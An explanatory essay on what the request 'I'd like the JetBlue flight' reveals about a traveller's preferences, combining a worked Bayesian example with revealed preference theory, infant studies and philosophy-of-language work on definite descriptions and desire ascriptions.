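# What a request for one flight reveals about a person's preferences

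## What one request for a flight tells a listener

A person who asks for a flight, a meal or a library book tells the listener which one she wants. Her request also gives the listener some evidence about her tastes, which a listener who will deal with her again can use to guess what she would want on another day. Economists make this kind of inference when they estimate preferences from what people buy. Psychologists study how observers, some only six months old, infer what a person wants from her behaviour, and computer scientists write programs that try to learn a user's tastes from her instructions. All of them face the problem that many different sets of tastes lead to the same request.

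A small example contains most of the difficulty. A traveller has three flights to choose from:

| Flight | Stops | Price |
|---|---|---|
| JetBlue | nonstop | $340 |
| American | one stop | $210 |
| Delta | one stop | $260 |

A customer tells a travel agent, "I'd like the JetBlue flight." *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) opens with this request. The fares in the example are fictitious.

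When a traveler asks for the JetBlue flight, the agent can try to work out which flight to book, why she wants it, and what to book for her next time, when she may not mention an airline. Choosing the flight is easy because there is only one JetBlue flight on the screen. Her reason is much harder to infer because her request fits at least two explanations: she may like the airline, or she may like that the flight is nonstop.

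Knowing why a traveller chose a flight is also different from knowing what to book for her next. If the same three flights come up next month at the same fares, and nothing about the traveller has changed, the agent can book JetBlue again without knowing why she liked it. He needs the reason only when the features JetBlue combined this time are split between airlines, for instance when JetBlue has a stop and Delta does not. Sometimes even a complete explanation doesn't help with the next trip. If she says she is using up a voucher, that reason no longer applies once the voucher is spent.

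### Options, features and weights

The *context* of a request consists of the options on offer, the occasion, and what the speaker and listener know. The *option set* is the list of options the speaker is choosing among, here three flights. A *feature* is a property that differs between the options. Carrier, number of stops and price are features of these flights, but having wings is not, because all three have them.

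*Preference weights* are numbers for how much a traveler likes or dislikes each feature of a flight. A flight's score is the sum of its features, each multiplied by her weight for that feature, and she should pick the flight with the highest score. Lin and colleagues call this formula a reward function and write it as r(ξ) = θ · φ(ξ), where φ(ξ) lists the features of flight ξ as numbers and θ lists the weights.

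Dollars make a convenient unit. Let J be the extra amount this traveller would pay to fly JetBlue rather than either of the other carriers, and let N be the extra amount she would pay to avoid a stop. If nothing else matters to her except the fare, the JetBlue flight scores J + N − 340, the American flight −210 and the Delta flight −260. She picks JetBlue whenever J + N is greater than 130. (Beating Delta takes only 80, so American is the rival that counts.)

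An agent who knows only her choice knows only that one inequality. J = 200 with N = 0 satisfies it, as do J = 0 with N = 200 and J = −50 with N = 200. The last pair describes a woman who rather dislikes JetBlue but accepts it to get a nonstop flight. Lin and colleagues mention this as a familiar problem for anyone who infers preferences from actions, because a choice cannot distinguish between two sets of weights that would have led to the same option.

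A *standing preference* is a preference that holds across many occasions. The traveller has a standing preference for JetBlue if J is 200 on this trip and on the next ten. But if J is 200 because of something peculiar to today, an agent who saves the number for future use has recorded a value that applies only to today.

### Six travellers who say the same sentence

Each traveller in the table below could look at the three flights and sincerely say "I'd like the JetBlue flight". The last column shows what each would want on a later trip when choosing between a one-stop JetBlue flight and a nonstop Delta flight at the same price.

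| The traveller | Why JetBlue, this time | What she would want on the later trip |
|---|---|---|
| is loyal to JetBlue | She likes the airline | JetBlue |
| wants a nonstop flight | It is the only nonstop of the three | Delta |
| has a voucher | $150 off makes it the cheapest, at $190 | Either, once the voucher has gone |
| is joining a colleague | The colleague already has a seat on it | The colleague's flight, if there is a colleague |
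| is booking for her mother | Her mother finds changing planes hard | Depends on who is flying |
| believes it lands earliest | She has misread the timetable | Whichever lands earliest |

Only the loyal traveller would clearly be glad that her agent had recorded "likes JetBlue". The voucher holder may care only about price, but an agent who looks at the listed fares sees her take the most expensive flight and wrongly concludes that price doesn't matter to her.

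The daughter's request is evidence of a lasting need, but the need is her mother's. If the agent saves it to the daughter's account, he may book her on expensive nonstop flights for years when she would happily have changed planes to save $130.

The traveller who has misread the timetable gets a bad result even today. She asked for her flight only because she wanted to arrive early, and the agent books exactly that flight, but she still doesn't arrive early. She might have ranked it last if she had applied the same preferences to the real timetable.

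### What the traveller believed, and what else she could have had

The philosopher Daniel Hausman explains in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* that economists treat a choice as the product of physical constraints, beliefs and preferences. To infer preferences from a choice, an observer has to know or assume the constraints and beliefs. Hausman's example is Romeo, who finds Juliet apparently dead and takes poison. Eloping with her was still possible, so his choice alone would suggest that he preferred death to eloping with her. In fact he would rather have eloped, but he didn't know she was alive.

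Some economists would rather explain preferences without referring to beliefs. Revealed preference theory, which began with a 1938 paper by Paul Samuelson, holds at its core that preferences are simply patterns in what people choose. This view is attractive because choices are the main evidence economists have, and if preferences are choices, economists avoid a risky inference from one to the other. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) replies that avoiding this inference helps little if the resulting predictions depend on beliefs anyway. It borrows an example from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, in which Sam eats a whole spoonful of wasabi, thinking it is avocado. An observer who concludes that Sam likes spoonfuls of wasabi will probably mispredict her next meal.

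The travel agent wants to predict what his client will choose. Beck describes how economists now use tools from Samuelson's programme to fit a scoring formula to a person's choices from some option sets, then use the formula to forecast her choices from option sets they have not observed. The agent does the same thing informally when he books the second trip based on the first.

More bookings would not necessarily show the listener which airline a traveller likes. The main test in revealed preference theory is consistency: someone who picks one option when another is available should not, on a different occasion, pick only the other when both are available. But a traveller who always believes, wrongly, that JetBlue lands earliest can pass that test for years by booking JetBlue every time, even if she has no liking for the airline. She will stop booking it once she reads the timetable correctly.

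Very young children already allow for both the options and the chooser's knowledge. Song, Baillargeon and Fisher (2014), in *The Development of Infants’ Use of Novel Verbal Information*, review an experiment by Guajardo and Woodward in which 12-month-olds watched a woman reach repeatedly for a teddy bear and never for the ball beside it. The experimenters then swapped the toys' positions. The infants looked longer when she reached for the ball than when she reached for the bear in its new place, and the researchers took this as a sign of surprise that she no longer wanted the bear. In other experiments, the second toy was absent while the infants watched her reach repeatedly for the first. When they later saw her choose between the two, they looked about equally long whichever she took, because they had no evidence that she preferred one to the other.

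*Twelve-Month-Olds' Understanding of Intention Transfer through Communication* (Cheung, Xiao and Lai, 2012) summarises two studies, one with infants aged twelve and a half months and one with six-month-olds, which found that infants treated repeated reaching as a sign of preference only if the person reaching could see both objects. Similarly, if the American flight never appeared on the traveller's screen, her request for JetBlue is no evidence that she would pay $130 more to avoid the American flight.

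Adults seem to infer a person's wants and beliefs together. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) models this as a joint inference, in which an observer uses a person's behaviour to estimate what she wants, believes and can see. This is harder than inferring only a preference from a choice. To simplify the problem, the calculation below assumes that the traveller has seen all three flights and made no mistake about them.

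A person's words provide evidence beyond the choice itself. Song and colleagues tested when infants begin to use this evidence. The infants heard a made-up word ("A dax!") before an agent reached for one of two objects, and then, in the test, a different made-up word ("A pilk!"). Seven-month-olds ignored the change and expected her to reach for the same object. Twelve-month-olds treated the new word as a sign that she might do something else, although they formed no definite expectation about what. A travel agent has much more information than a one-year-old, since he knows what "JetBlue" means and that the traveller could have said "nonstop". If he states his assumptions, he can calculate how much the availability of "nonstop" should change his estimate of the traveller's preferences.

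### Bayes' rule

The tool for the job is Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis after some evidence has come in:

P(H given E) = P(H) × P(E given H) ÷ P(E)

Here H is a hypothesis, such as "she is loyal to JetBlue", and E is the evidence, her request. P(H) is the *prior*, the probability the agent gives the hypothesis before she makes the request. P(E given H) is the *likelihood*, the probability that a loyal traveller would make this request. P(E) is the probability that a traveller of any sort would make it. The answer, P(H given E), is the *posterior*.

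The most common mistake is to confuse the likelihood with the posterior. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) illustrates the difference with American deaths in 2000. People aged 75 or older made up 57 percent of those who died, but only about 8 percent of people in that age group died. The figures differ by a factor of seven because the first is a share of deaths and the second is a share of older people. Similarly, loyal travellers may nearly always say "JetBlue" while most of the people who say "JetBlue" are not loyal.

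The odds form of Bayes' rule is quicker for comparing two hypotheses. To get the odds of one hypothesis against the other after seeing the evidence, multiply the odds before seeing it by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the evidence under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. If both hypotheses predict the evidence equally well, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

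### From one in ten to one in three

Suppose the agent's customers come in three types. One in ten will fly JetBlue whatever it costs, six in ten care only about getting a nonstop flight, and three in ten want the cheapest fare. These proportions are the priors.

If the traveller clicks on the JetBlue flight without saying anything, the choice is the only evidence. The loyal type would certainly click on it, and so would the nonstop type, because it is the only nonstop flight. The cheapest-fare type would click on American. The probability of the click is therefore 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7, and the posterior probability of the loyal type is 0.1 ÷ 0.7 = 1/7, or about 0.14.

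The rise is small, even though the click looks like direct evidence of a preference for JetBlue. The loyal and nonstop types would both have clicked on the same flight, so the odds of loyal to nonstop stay at 1 to 6. The click only rules out the bargain hunters, whose probability is divided between the other two types in proportion to their earlier probabilities.

To interpret her request, the agent needs a model of how people choose words, and a crude one is enough. In this example, we assume that half the time speakers just want to identify the flight. "JetBlue" and "nonstop" both do that, so they use the two equally often. The other half of the time, they name the feature they care about. Lin and colleagues have a formal model of the speaker built on a similar mixture. We leave out labels based on price, such as "the $340 one".

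A loyal traveller then says "JetBlue" with probability 0.75: half of the half in which any label will do, plus all of the half in which she names what she cares about. A nonstop traveller says "JetBlue" with probability 0.25, because she uses the airline's name only when any label will do, and then only half the time. Counting heads in a crowd of 1,000 customers makes the rest easy to follow:

| Type | Customers | Choose the JetBlue flight | Ask for "JetBlue" | Ask for "nonstop" |
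|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal | 100 | 100 | 75 | 25 |
| Wants nonstop | 600 | 600 | 150 | 450 |
| Wants cheapest | 300 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 700 | 225 | 475 |

Of the 225 people who ask for "the JetBlue flight", 75, or 1/3, are loyal. The odds form gives the same result. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 6 by the likelihood ratio of 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3 gives odds of 3 to 6, which is a probability of 1/3.

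If she had said "I'd like the nonstop flight" instead, the agent would have booked the same seat but formed a different opinion of her. Only 25 of the 475 people who say that are loyal, or 1 in 19. Loyal travelers and the others choose the same flight, but the agent can partly tell them apart by how they ask for it.

So the request is evidence of loyalty, because it raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.33. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes incremental evidence, meaning how much a new fact raises a probability, from total evidence, meaning how high the probability is after everything has been counted. The request is strong incremental evidence of loyalty but weak total evidence, since the traveller is still twice as likely to have simply wanted a nonstop flight.

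Suppose that on the next trip the agent can book a one-stop JetBlue flight or a nonstop Delta flight at the same price, and the traveller has left the choice to him. If he books JetBlue because he remembers that she asked for it, he will be wrong two times in three, so he should book Delta. He would also have booked Delta on the evidence of the silent click, and with more confidence, because JetBlue would then have been wrong six times in seven. Whether he should book without asking her depends on how bad a wrong ticket would be.

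### The same sentence with a different Delta flight

If the $260 Delta flight in the original table were also nonstop, the agent should draw a stronger conclusion from the same request from the traveller.

A nonstop traveller who cares only about stops has two flights that suit her equally. Suppose she picks JetBlue half the time. Of the 600 nonstop customers, 300 now choose JetBlue, alongside all 100 loyal ones. The choice alone raises the probability that a customer is loyal from 1/7 to 100 in 400, or 1/4. Choosing JetBlue is now some evidence of loyalty, because a traveller who only wanted to avoid a stop could have taken the other flight.

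"Nonstop" no longer picks out one flight, so a speaker who wants to identify hers has to say "JetBlue". All 100 loyal travellers say it, whether they are identifying the flight or naming what they care about. Of the 300 nonstop travellers who chose JetBlue, the 150 who are identifying the flight say "JetBlue", and the 150 who are naming what they care about ask for "a nonstop flight". So 250 people say "JetBlue" and 100 of them are loyal, which makes the probability that a person who says it is loyal 0.4.

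The extra evidence comes from the choice. In the first option set, the choice contributes a likelihood ratio of 1 between loyal and nonstop, and the words contribute 3, for a combined ratio of 3. In the second, the choice and the words each contribute 2, for a combined ratio of 4. The words are weaker evidence in the second set because a speaker who has only one usable label reveals less by using it.

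An agent who records only her request can't tell these two cases apart. He also has to record the flights she was choosing from, including the ones she turned down.

The result also depends heavily on how the nonstop traveller chooses between flights with the same number of stops. If she cares about price even slightly, she always takes Delta at $260. Then, of the agent's three types, only the loyal traveller would choose JetBlue, so the probability of loyalty given the same request is 1 instead of 0.4, even though her price preference was too small to affect the first booking.

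### Where the numbers come from

The priors are invented, and of these, only the ratio of loyal travellers to nonstop travellers matters after her choice. The share of bargain hunters makes no difference because none of them would have chosen JetBlue. If that share rises from 0.3 to 0.65 and the ratio of loyal to nonstop travellers stays at 1 to 6, the probability that she is loyal is still 1/3.

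Real surveys give only loose guidance on that ratio. Airlines for America's *A4A Air Travel Survey Key Findings March 2026* (2026) reports that when several airlines offer flights, 87 percent of respondents put price or value among their three most important criteria, 78 percent schedule convenience, and 33 percent the benefits of a loyalty programme. The polling firm Ipsos ran the survey for this trade association in January 2026 and screened 3,847 American adults, according to Airlines for America's *Nearly Half of Americans Chose to Travel by Air in 2025* (2026). The figures suggest that loyalty usually comes behind price and schedule, but they don't give the share of each type of traveller, because one person can count towards all three percentages. The published list also has no separate entry for nonstop flights.

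Two agents can also have good reasons to start from different priors. Suppose one answers the telephone for JetBlue's frequent flyers, where 40 percent of callers are loyal, 30 percent want a nonstop flight and 30 percent want the cheapest. She hears the same sentence about the same three flights, and for her the odds rise from 4:3 to 12:3, so the caller is loyal with probability 0.8. She should book JetBlue for the next trip. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people who disagree about priors can still agree about likelihoods. These two agents agree that the words multiply the odds by three, but they disagree about who is likely to be calling.

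Bayes' rule can only divide probability among the hypotheses it is given, and the three pure types leave out most of the six travellers described earlier. Sometimes an omission has little effect. Suppose one in ten bargain hunters has a $150 JetBlue voucher, and those who do say "JetBlue" a quarter of the time. Including them lowers the probability of "loyal" from 0.33 to 0.32. Leaving out travellers who want to join a colleague on board could matter much more if the agent works for a firm whose staff usually travel in pairs.

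The calculation also assumes that the traveller's weights will stay the same on the next trip. Hausman says he has no general preference between a cup of coffee and a bottle of beer, because his preference depends on the time of day, the weather and what he is eating. If this traveller's preference for nonstop flights also depends on circumstances, the agent could correctly identify her reason for today's request and still misjudge which flight she would want next month.

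The assumption about how people talk has the least support. The half-and-half split between naming what they care about and only identifying the flight is a guess, and the answer depends heavily on it. If speakers only ever identified the flight, "JetBlue" would be equally likely from both types, and the agent would learn nothing from the word beyond what it learned from the click. The word would be conclusive if speakers always named what they cared about. With the original priors, they would have to do so more than five times in seven for the agent's best guess about the next trip to switch from Delta to JetBlue.

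The inference also depends on which labels people use for the flight. If "the $340 flight" is a third label, as common as the other two, the probability of loyalty after hearing "JetBlue" is 0.4 rather than 0.33, because a nonstop traveller has another way to identify the flight without naming the airline. But people may well refer to flights by airline out of habit, much as they refer to books by title. If nine in ten of those who are merely identifying the flight say "JetBlue" and one in ten says "nonstop", then a loyal traveller says "JetBlue" with probability 0.95 and a nonstop traveller with probability 0.45, so the agent who hears it should put the probability of loyalty at about 0.26.

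## What the sentence "I'd like the JetBlue flight" says and leaves out

The travel agent's calculation rested on a guess about how often travellers name what they care about rather than only identify the flight. Philosophers of language have studied both parts of the request. "The JetBlue flight" is a definite description, a phrase of the form "the so-and-so", and philosophers disagree about what speakers do with such phrases. "I'd like" reports a desire and is a polite substitute for "I want". In a separate literature on the verb "want", philosophers ask what must be true of a person for anyone to truly say that she wants something.

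### Smith's murderer and the JetBlue flight

Suppose a woman finds Smith's body and says, "Smith's murderer is insane." She doesn't know who killed him, but Smith was very lovable and the killing was brutal, so she thinks whoever did it must be insane. Later, a spectator at Jones's trial for the murder sees Jones behaving oddly in the dock and says the same sentence, meaning Jones. In *Reference and Definite Descriptions*, Donnellan (1966) calls a description *attributive* when the speaker means whoever or whatever fits it, as the woman does. He calls it *referential* when the speaker uses it to direct the audience to a particular person or thing, as the spectator does.

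The difference matters if no one fits the description. If Smith killed himself, the woman who found him has said nothing true of anyone, but the spectator has still called Jones insane, and Jones could fairly object.

Questions work the same way. A party guest sees a man holding a martini glass and asks, "Who is the man drinking a martini?" Even if the glass holds only water, someone can tell her who he is. The chairman of the Teetotalers Union might ask the same question after hearing that a man is drinking a martini at the union's party. If no man there is drinking one, the chairman's question isn't about anyone.

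Of Donnellan's examples, the order "Bring me the book on the table" is the closest to a booking. If the speaker has a particular book in mind and it is lying beside the table, the listener can fetch it and ask whether it is the one she meant. But suppose she has just heard that someone put a book on her prize antique table, where nothing should be. Then only a book on the table will do, and if there isn't one, nobody can obey the order.

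Suppose the agent discovers that his screen has swapped two airlines. The nonstop flight at $340 is American's, and the one-stop flight at $210 is JetBlue's. A traveller who used "the JetBlue flight" referentially meant the nonstop flight she was looking at, and the agent can ask her whether she still wants it. If she used the phrase attributively, she meant whichever flight was JetBlue's, so she has asked for the one-stop flight.

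A traveller can use the phrase attributively without being loyal to JetBlue. The traveller with a JetBlue voucher means "whichever flight is JetBlue's", though she has no liking for the airline. A loyal customer may use the phrase referentially, to point out the nonstop flight on the screen, and she will change her mind when she learns that American operates it. An agent who knew that a traveller had used the phrase attributively would know that the airline mattered to today's request, but not whether it would matter next month.

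A listener can't tell from the traveller's wording, or from what she knows, which use she intends. Donnellan imagines a speaker who believes that Jones murdered Smith but calls Smith's murderer insane because of how Smith died. If the killer turns out to be someone else, and insane, the speaker can claim to have been right. The use was attributive even though the speaker thought Jones was the murderer. Similarly, a traveller can see which flight is JetBlue's and still mean "whichever is JetBlue's". Donnellan concludes that the use generally depends on the speaker's intentions.

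"The JetBlue flight" is an *identifying description* because it picks out one option from the others, whether or not it also gives the person's reason for wanting that option.

### Kripke's reply

Donnellan aimed his examples partly at Bertrand Russell's theory that "the F is G" means that there is exactly one F and it is G. The philosopher Saul Kripke doubted that the examples counted against this theory. His reply distinguishes what words mean from what a speaker means by them. *Kripke on Donnellan*, a University of Notre Dame teaching handout, gives his example of someone who says, "The cops are around the corner." The words mean that the police are around the corner, but the speaker may well mean that it is time to leave. "The cops are inside the bank" is a different kind of case because the word "bank" has two meanings.

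Kripke extends this to reference. The *semantic referent* of a description is whatever the words pick out by their ordinary meaning. The *speaker's referent* is, roughly, the thing the speaker wants to talk about and believes the words pick out. For the party guest, the speaker's referent is the man with the glass of water, even though he doesn't fit her words.

In *Speaker's Reference and Semantic Reference*, Kripke (1977) tests whether Donnellan's examples count against Russell by imagining a community whose language follows Russell's theory by stipulation. Its members would sometimes be wrong about what was in a man's glass and still manage to talk about him. Kripke argues only that, since this would happen in a language for which Russell's theory was true, its happening in English can't show that the theory is false of English. He tentatively thinks the theory probably does fail, but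 because people say "the table" when the world contains many tables. Similarly, JetBlue has many flights, and the traveller's phrase "the JetBlue flight" picks out one of them only because the agent's screen shows one.

Donnellan and Kripke are closer than this suggests, since both deny that the words have two meanings. They disagree about whether the speaker's intention can affect the truth of her statement when her description fits nothing, which hardly matters to the travel agent. On Donnellan's view, the agent has to work out which way the traveller was using the phrase, while on Kripke's, he knows what the phrase means but has to work out what she meant by it. He needs the same evidence about her in both cases, and once he knows what she meant, he still has to find out why she wants it.

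### Why a speaker picks one label over another

In *When Redundancy Is Useful*, Judith Degen and colleagues (2020) studied why people include more words than they need to identify an object. In an online game, one player saw several objects and had to tell another which was the target. Speakers often mentioned an object's colour when its size alone would have identified it, but were much less likely to mention size when colour was enough. They added more unnecessary words when the other objects were more varied, and they mentioned colour more often when it was unusual, as with a blue banana.

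Degen and colleagues explain these results with a model in which a speaker weighs the effort of saying a word against its usefulness to the listener. In this model, words are imperfect clues. People may disagree about whether an object is "small" but rarely about whether it is blue, so adding the colour can help even when the listener doesn't strictly need it to identify the object.

Suppose the traveller asks for "the nonstop JetBlue flight". "JetBlue" would have been enough to identify it, so the agent may conclude that she added "nonstop" because she cares about stops. But she may have added it only to help him find the right line on the screen. The experiment doesn't show which is more likely, because its participants were only identifying things, such as a blue banana, and not asking for things they wanted. The agent also needs to know how often people who want something name their reason.

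Speakers can also reuse labels from earlier conversations. Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark, in *Conceptual Pacts and Lexical Choice in Conversation* (1996), had pairs of people match picture cards over several rounds. When the cards included more than one shoe, the speaker needed a specific word such as "loafer". Speakers often kept the specific word in later rounds with only one shoe, when "shoe" would have worked. They were less likely to keep it with a new partner. Brennan and Clark call such an agreed label a conceptual pact.

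A travel agent helps to make these pacts. If he says "There's a JetBlue flight at $340", a traveller who only wants to identify the flight will probably repeat the airline's name. The earlier calculation assumed that such travellers say "JetBlue" half the time. If they always say it, the probability that a traveller who says "JetBlue" is loyal falls from 1/3 to 1/4. If the agent has been calling the flight "the nonstop one" and the traveller switches to "the JetBlue one", her wording is much stronger evidence of loyalty. An agent who wants to learn from a customer's wording should therefore take into account how he described the flight himself.

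### Fiona's fish

An agent who knows which flight the traveller means may still not know every condition it must meet to satisfy her. The philosopher Delia Graff Fara argued in 2013 that people leave such conditions out of true statements about what they want. In her example, "Fiona wants to catch a fish" is true, even though Fiona wants an edible fish big enough for a meal and would not have what she wants if she caught a poisoned minnow.

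By contrast, if Fiona believes that she has caught a fish, and she has caught a poisoned minnow, her belief is true. Many philosophers had assumed that desire follows the same pattern, with satisfaction in place of truth. Grant and Phillips-Brown (2019), in *Getting what you want*, divide this assumption into three steps. First, if "Fiona wants to catch a fish" is true, then Fiona stands in the wanting relation to the proposition that she catches a fish. Second, if she stands in that relation, she has a desire with that proposition as its content. Third, if she has such a desire, she has one that is satisfied in exactly the possible situations in which she catches a fish. Together, the steps imply that Fiona has a desire that catching a poisoned minnow would satisfy. Fara denied that Fiona has any such desire, so she rejected at least one of the steps.

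David Braun defended all three in 2015, partly by arguing that Fiona may have several desires at once. He compares them to events. When a ball spins at a particular rate, several events plausibly happen at once, including its spinning at exactly that rate and its spinning at a rate within some range. The minnow would likewise satisfy Fiona's desire to catch a fish but not her desire for an edible fish. The meaning of "her desire" would then not be enough to pick out one of them, though Fara can use the phrase to talk about the more specific desire, much as the party guest talks about the man with the glass. Braun also distinguishes satisfying a desire from satisfying the person who has it, so Fiona can be thoroughly dissatisfied with her minnow even though it satisfied one of her desires.

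Both sides appeal to intuitions about when people get what they want. Shaw (2020) points out in *Desire and Satisfaction* that philosophers have used such intuitions as data for theories of desire without examining satisfaction itself in much detail.

### Millie's milk and Trina's tree

Grant and Phillips-Brown try to settle the question without those intuitions, by looking at what people are disposed to do. In their example, Millie is eating a chocolate chip cookie and says, "I want to drink some milk, but the milk in the refrigerator is spoiled." Nothing is stopping her from drinking the spoiled milk, but she doesn't drink it and isn't disposed to. Grant and Phillips-Brown assume that people are disposed to do what they believe will satisfy their desires. If Millie had a desire that any milk at all would satisfy, she would be disposed to drink the spoiled milk, since she believes it is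 the only milk available. So she has no such desire, even though she wants to drink milk.

Millie's statement that she wants milk is true, even though she wants fresh milk in particular. A critic could call it false but helpful, so Grant and Phillips-Brown test it by asking whether she would have to take it back. Brigitte, who lives just outside Paris in Issy-les-Moulineaux, tells people at a party in London that she lives in Paris. If someone presses her, she has to admit that she doesn't. Yannick, who lives in the Marais, a district of Paris, can say the same thing and has nothing to take back, because "the Marais" only adds detail. Millie is like Yannick, because she can add that she wants the milk to be fresh without taking back that she wants milk. By the same test, a traveller who asks for the JetBlue flight because it is nonstop has said something true. If the agent says she really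 wants a nonstop flight, she can agree and still say that she wants the JetBlue flight.

Another objection is that Millie *is* disposed to drink the spoiled milk, but her wish not to be sick stops her. Dispositions can be blocked in this way. Portia, for example, wants a Porsche but doesn't buy one because it would ruin her. To rule out this explanation, Grant and Phillips-Brown describe Trina, who wants a tree planted in her garden by the end of the day to hide her neighbour's full-size copy of Michelangelo's *David*. The only trees she can get today are bonsais. If someone offered to plant one at no trouble to her, she wouldn't care either way, because it wouldn't hide the statue. She has no competing desire that could be blocking a disposition to plant it.

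Braun might answer that dispositions follow what would make a person feel satisfied, so they are no guide to her individual desires. Grant and Phillips-Brown reply with the example of someone who works to make his name live on after his death, though he takes no pleasure in merely trying and knows he won't be around to enjoy success. His disposition to do the work follows his desire even though he doesn't expect to feel satisfied. This is a good reply to the claim that *all* such dispositions are directed at a feeling, but it is less effective against Braun's way of counting desires. He could still hold that Millie has an unspecific desire for milk that moves her only when a more specific one agrees with it, although he would then have to explain why it never moves her by itself.

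For the agent, the disagreement is about how to record the traveller's desires. Suppose that a week after the booking, JetBlue adds a stop to the flight and keeps the fare at $340. The nonstop traveller still has the JetBlue flight she asked for, but she would never have chosen it with a stop. On Braun's view, she may have one desire that the altered flight satisfies and another that it doesn't. On Grant and Phillips-Brown's view, she never had a desire that just any version of the JetBlue flight would satisfy. Both views imply that the agent should ring her before he leaves her on the altered flight.

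Portia and Trina are more useful to the agent, because both turn something down but only Portia is attracted to what she refuses. She gives the Porsche a positive weight that its price outweighs, while Trina gives no weight to having a tree as such. A traveller who refuses a $900 JetBlue flight could be like either of them. To find out which, the agent can remove the drawbacks, as the person who offered to plant the bonsai did. If the JetBlue flight matched the alternative in price and stops and she didn't care which one she took, he would have good evidence that she has no liking for the airline.

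Trina's example also suggests that the omitted conditions come from a person's reason for wanting something. She wants the tree to hide the statue, and only someone who knows this can work out that an oak would do and a bonsai wouldn't.

### From the striper to fish, and from tonight to other nights

Even if the traveller has left out some conditions, the agent may hope to draw more general conclusions from what she did say. If she wants the JetBlue flight and it is nonstop, the agent might conclude that she wants a JetBlue flight, or that she wants a nonstop one. In *On the monotonicity of desire ascriptions* (2018), a set of unfinished notes, the linguist Kai von Fintel defends inferences of this form. In one of his examples, Alex orders the striped bass, Billy asks, "You want fish?", and Alex agrees. Von Fintel argues that Billy is right to draw this conclusion, because wanting something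 specific implies wanting anything more general that it entails.

His account of "want" explains why. A person wants p if p is true in all the situations she ranks best among those that fit her beliefs. If Alex gets striped bass in all the best situations, Alex gets fish in all of them, because striped bass is fish. Von Fintel makes an exception for anything the person believes is already settled. If every dish on the menu were fish, ordering the bass would not imply that Alex wanted fish. By the same rule, a traveller's choice among three JetBlue flights doesn't imply that she wants to fly JetBlue.

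Von Fintel agrees with Fara that a badly cooked fish wouldn't satisfy Alex, but he thinks that people who say what someone wants are describing the best situations open to her, not what would satisfy her. Those situations may all contain fish, even though many situations containing fish are bad.

His account permits many conclusions about what the traveller wants. In all the best situations open to her on the first screen, she flies JetBlue, flies nonstop and pays $340. It follows that she wants to do each of these things, whichever of the six travellers she is. All three conclusions could be true, but the agent could not learn her reason from any of them.

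The restaurant example also shows that what someone wants on one occasion may not be what they want on another. When Billy says he thought Alex was a vegetarian, Alex replies, "Mostly, but once in a while I have some seafood." Billy is right that Alex wants fish tonight. If he concluded that Alex likes fish for dinner and booked a seafood restaurant for next week, he would be making a much riskier inference, which von Fintel's argument doesn't support.

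### Wanting JetBlue on one screen and not on another

In *Desire*, Blumberg and Hawthorne argue that what a person truly wants depends on which alternatives are under discussion. They begin with a puzzle in which Bill's reckless brother has staked the family fortune on the upcoming toss of three fair coins. If all three land heads, the fortune doubles. If the first lands heads and either of the others lands tails, the family loses everything. If the first lands tails, nothing happens.

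It seems true that Bill wants all three coins to land heads. It also seems true that he wants the first coin to land tails, because if it lands heads, the family has a three in four chance of ruin. But nobody can sensibly say both together. Bill cares only about the money, so he isn't torn between two values the way someone might be if they wanted both to see friends at a party and to stay home and finish a paper.

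Blumberg and Hawthorne's solution is that speakers divide up the possibilities differently for the two statements. The context supplies a set of mutually exclusive propositions, called *alternatives*, and the person ranks them. She wants p if every top-ranked alternative entails p. When the alternatives are "first coin heads" and "first coin tails", Bill ranks tails higher. When they are "three heads", "first coin tails" and "anything else", he ranks three heads highest. His attitude to money doesn't change, but no single set makes both statements true.

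They add two requirements. First, every alternative must settle whether p is true, which is why nobody can assess "Bill wants three heads" using only the alternatives "first coin heads" and "first coin tails". Second, if a top-ranked alternative entails p, every alternative that entails p must rank above every one that rules p out. Otherwise, the statement is neither true nor false, and listeners hear it as wrong.

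For example, a man who is running late might have to let a friend order dinner for him. He likes the spaghetti most, finds the chicken average and hates the lasagna. Because the spaghetti is available, he can truly say, "I don't want my friend to order chicken for me," even though he would rather have the chicken than the lasagna.

The same thing can happen to the JetBlue flight. A traveller might be willing to pay $200 extra to avoid a stop but nothing extra for any airline, so J = 0 and N = 200. The only change on the second screen is that Delta now flies nonstop.

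| Flight | First screen | Her score | Second screen | Her score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JetBlue | nonstop, $340 | −140 | nonstop, $340 | −140 |
| American | one stop, $210 | −210 | one stop, $210 | −210 |
| Delta | one stop, $260 | −260 | nonstop, $260 | −60 |

JetBlue has the highest score on the first screen, so she can truly say that she wants the JetBlue flight, but Delta has the highest score on the second, so there she can truly say that she doesn't want it. JetBlue's score hasn't changed, and it is still higher than American's. Her two weights haven't changed either, so she hasn't changed her mind about anything.

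An agent who saved only "wants JetBlue" and "doesn't want JetBlue" would have two notes that seem to contradict each other. If he had also saved the screens, he could learn more from the two notes together than from either alone. Her first statement implies that J + N is greater than 130. Her weights are the same on the second screen, so she still prefers JetBlue to American there. She must therefore prefer Delta to JetBlue, which means J is less than 80. It follows that N is greater than 50, so she would pay more than $50 to avoid a stop. Her request for JetBlue couldn't have shown this by itself, because a loyal traveller with J = 200 and N = 0 would have made the same request, and would have wanted JetBlue on the second screen too.

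The requirement about ranking makes some ways of speaking more informative than others. Suppose the first screen also lists a one-stop JetBlue flight at $360, and the traveller says, "I want to fly JetBlue." For the loyal traveller with J = 200 and N = 0, the two JetBlue flights score −140 and −160, both better than American's −210 and Delta's −260, so her statement is true. For the nonstop traveller, the JetBlue flights score −140 and −360. One is her favourite of the four flights and the other is her least favourite, so on Blumberg and Hawthorne's account she can't properly say that she wants to fly JetBlue. The agent could reasonably object, "But what if I put you on the one with a stop?" So a customer who says this when both JetBlue flights are listed gives better evidence of loyalty than one who asks for the only JetBlue flight on the screen.

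Even this depends on how she groups the flights on the screen. If she is comparing JetBlue with all the other airlines together, and trusts the agent to find her the best flight in whichever group she picks, then JetBlue is worth −140 to her and the other group −210. So she can truthfully say that she wants to fly JetBlue, although she cares only about stops.

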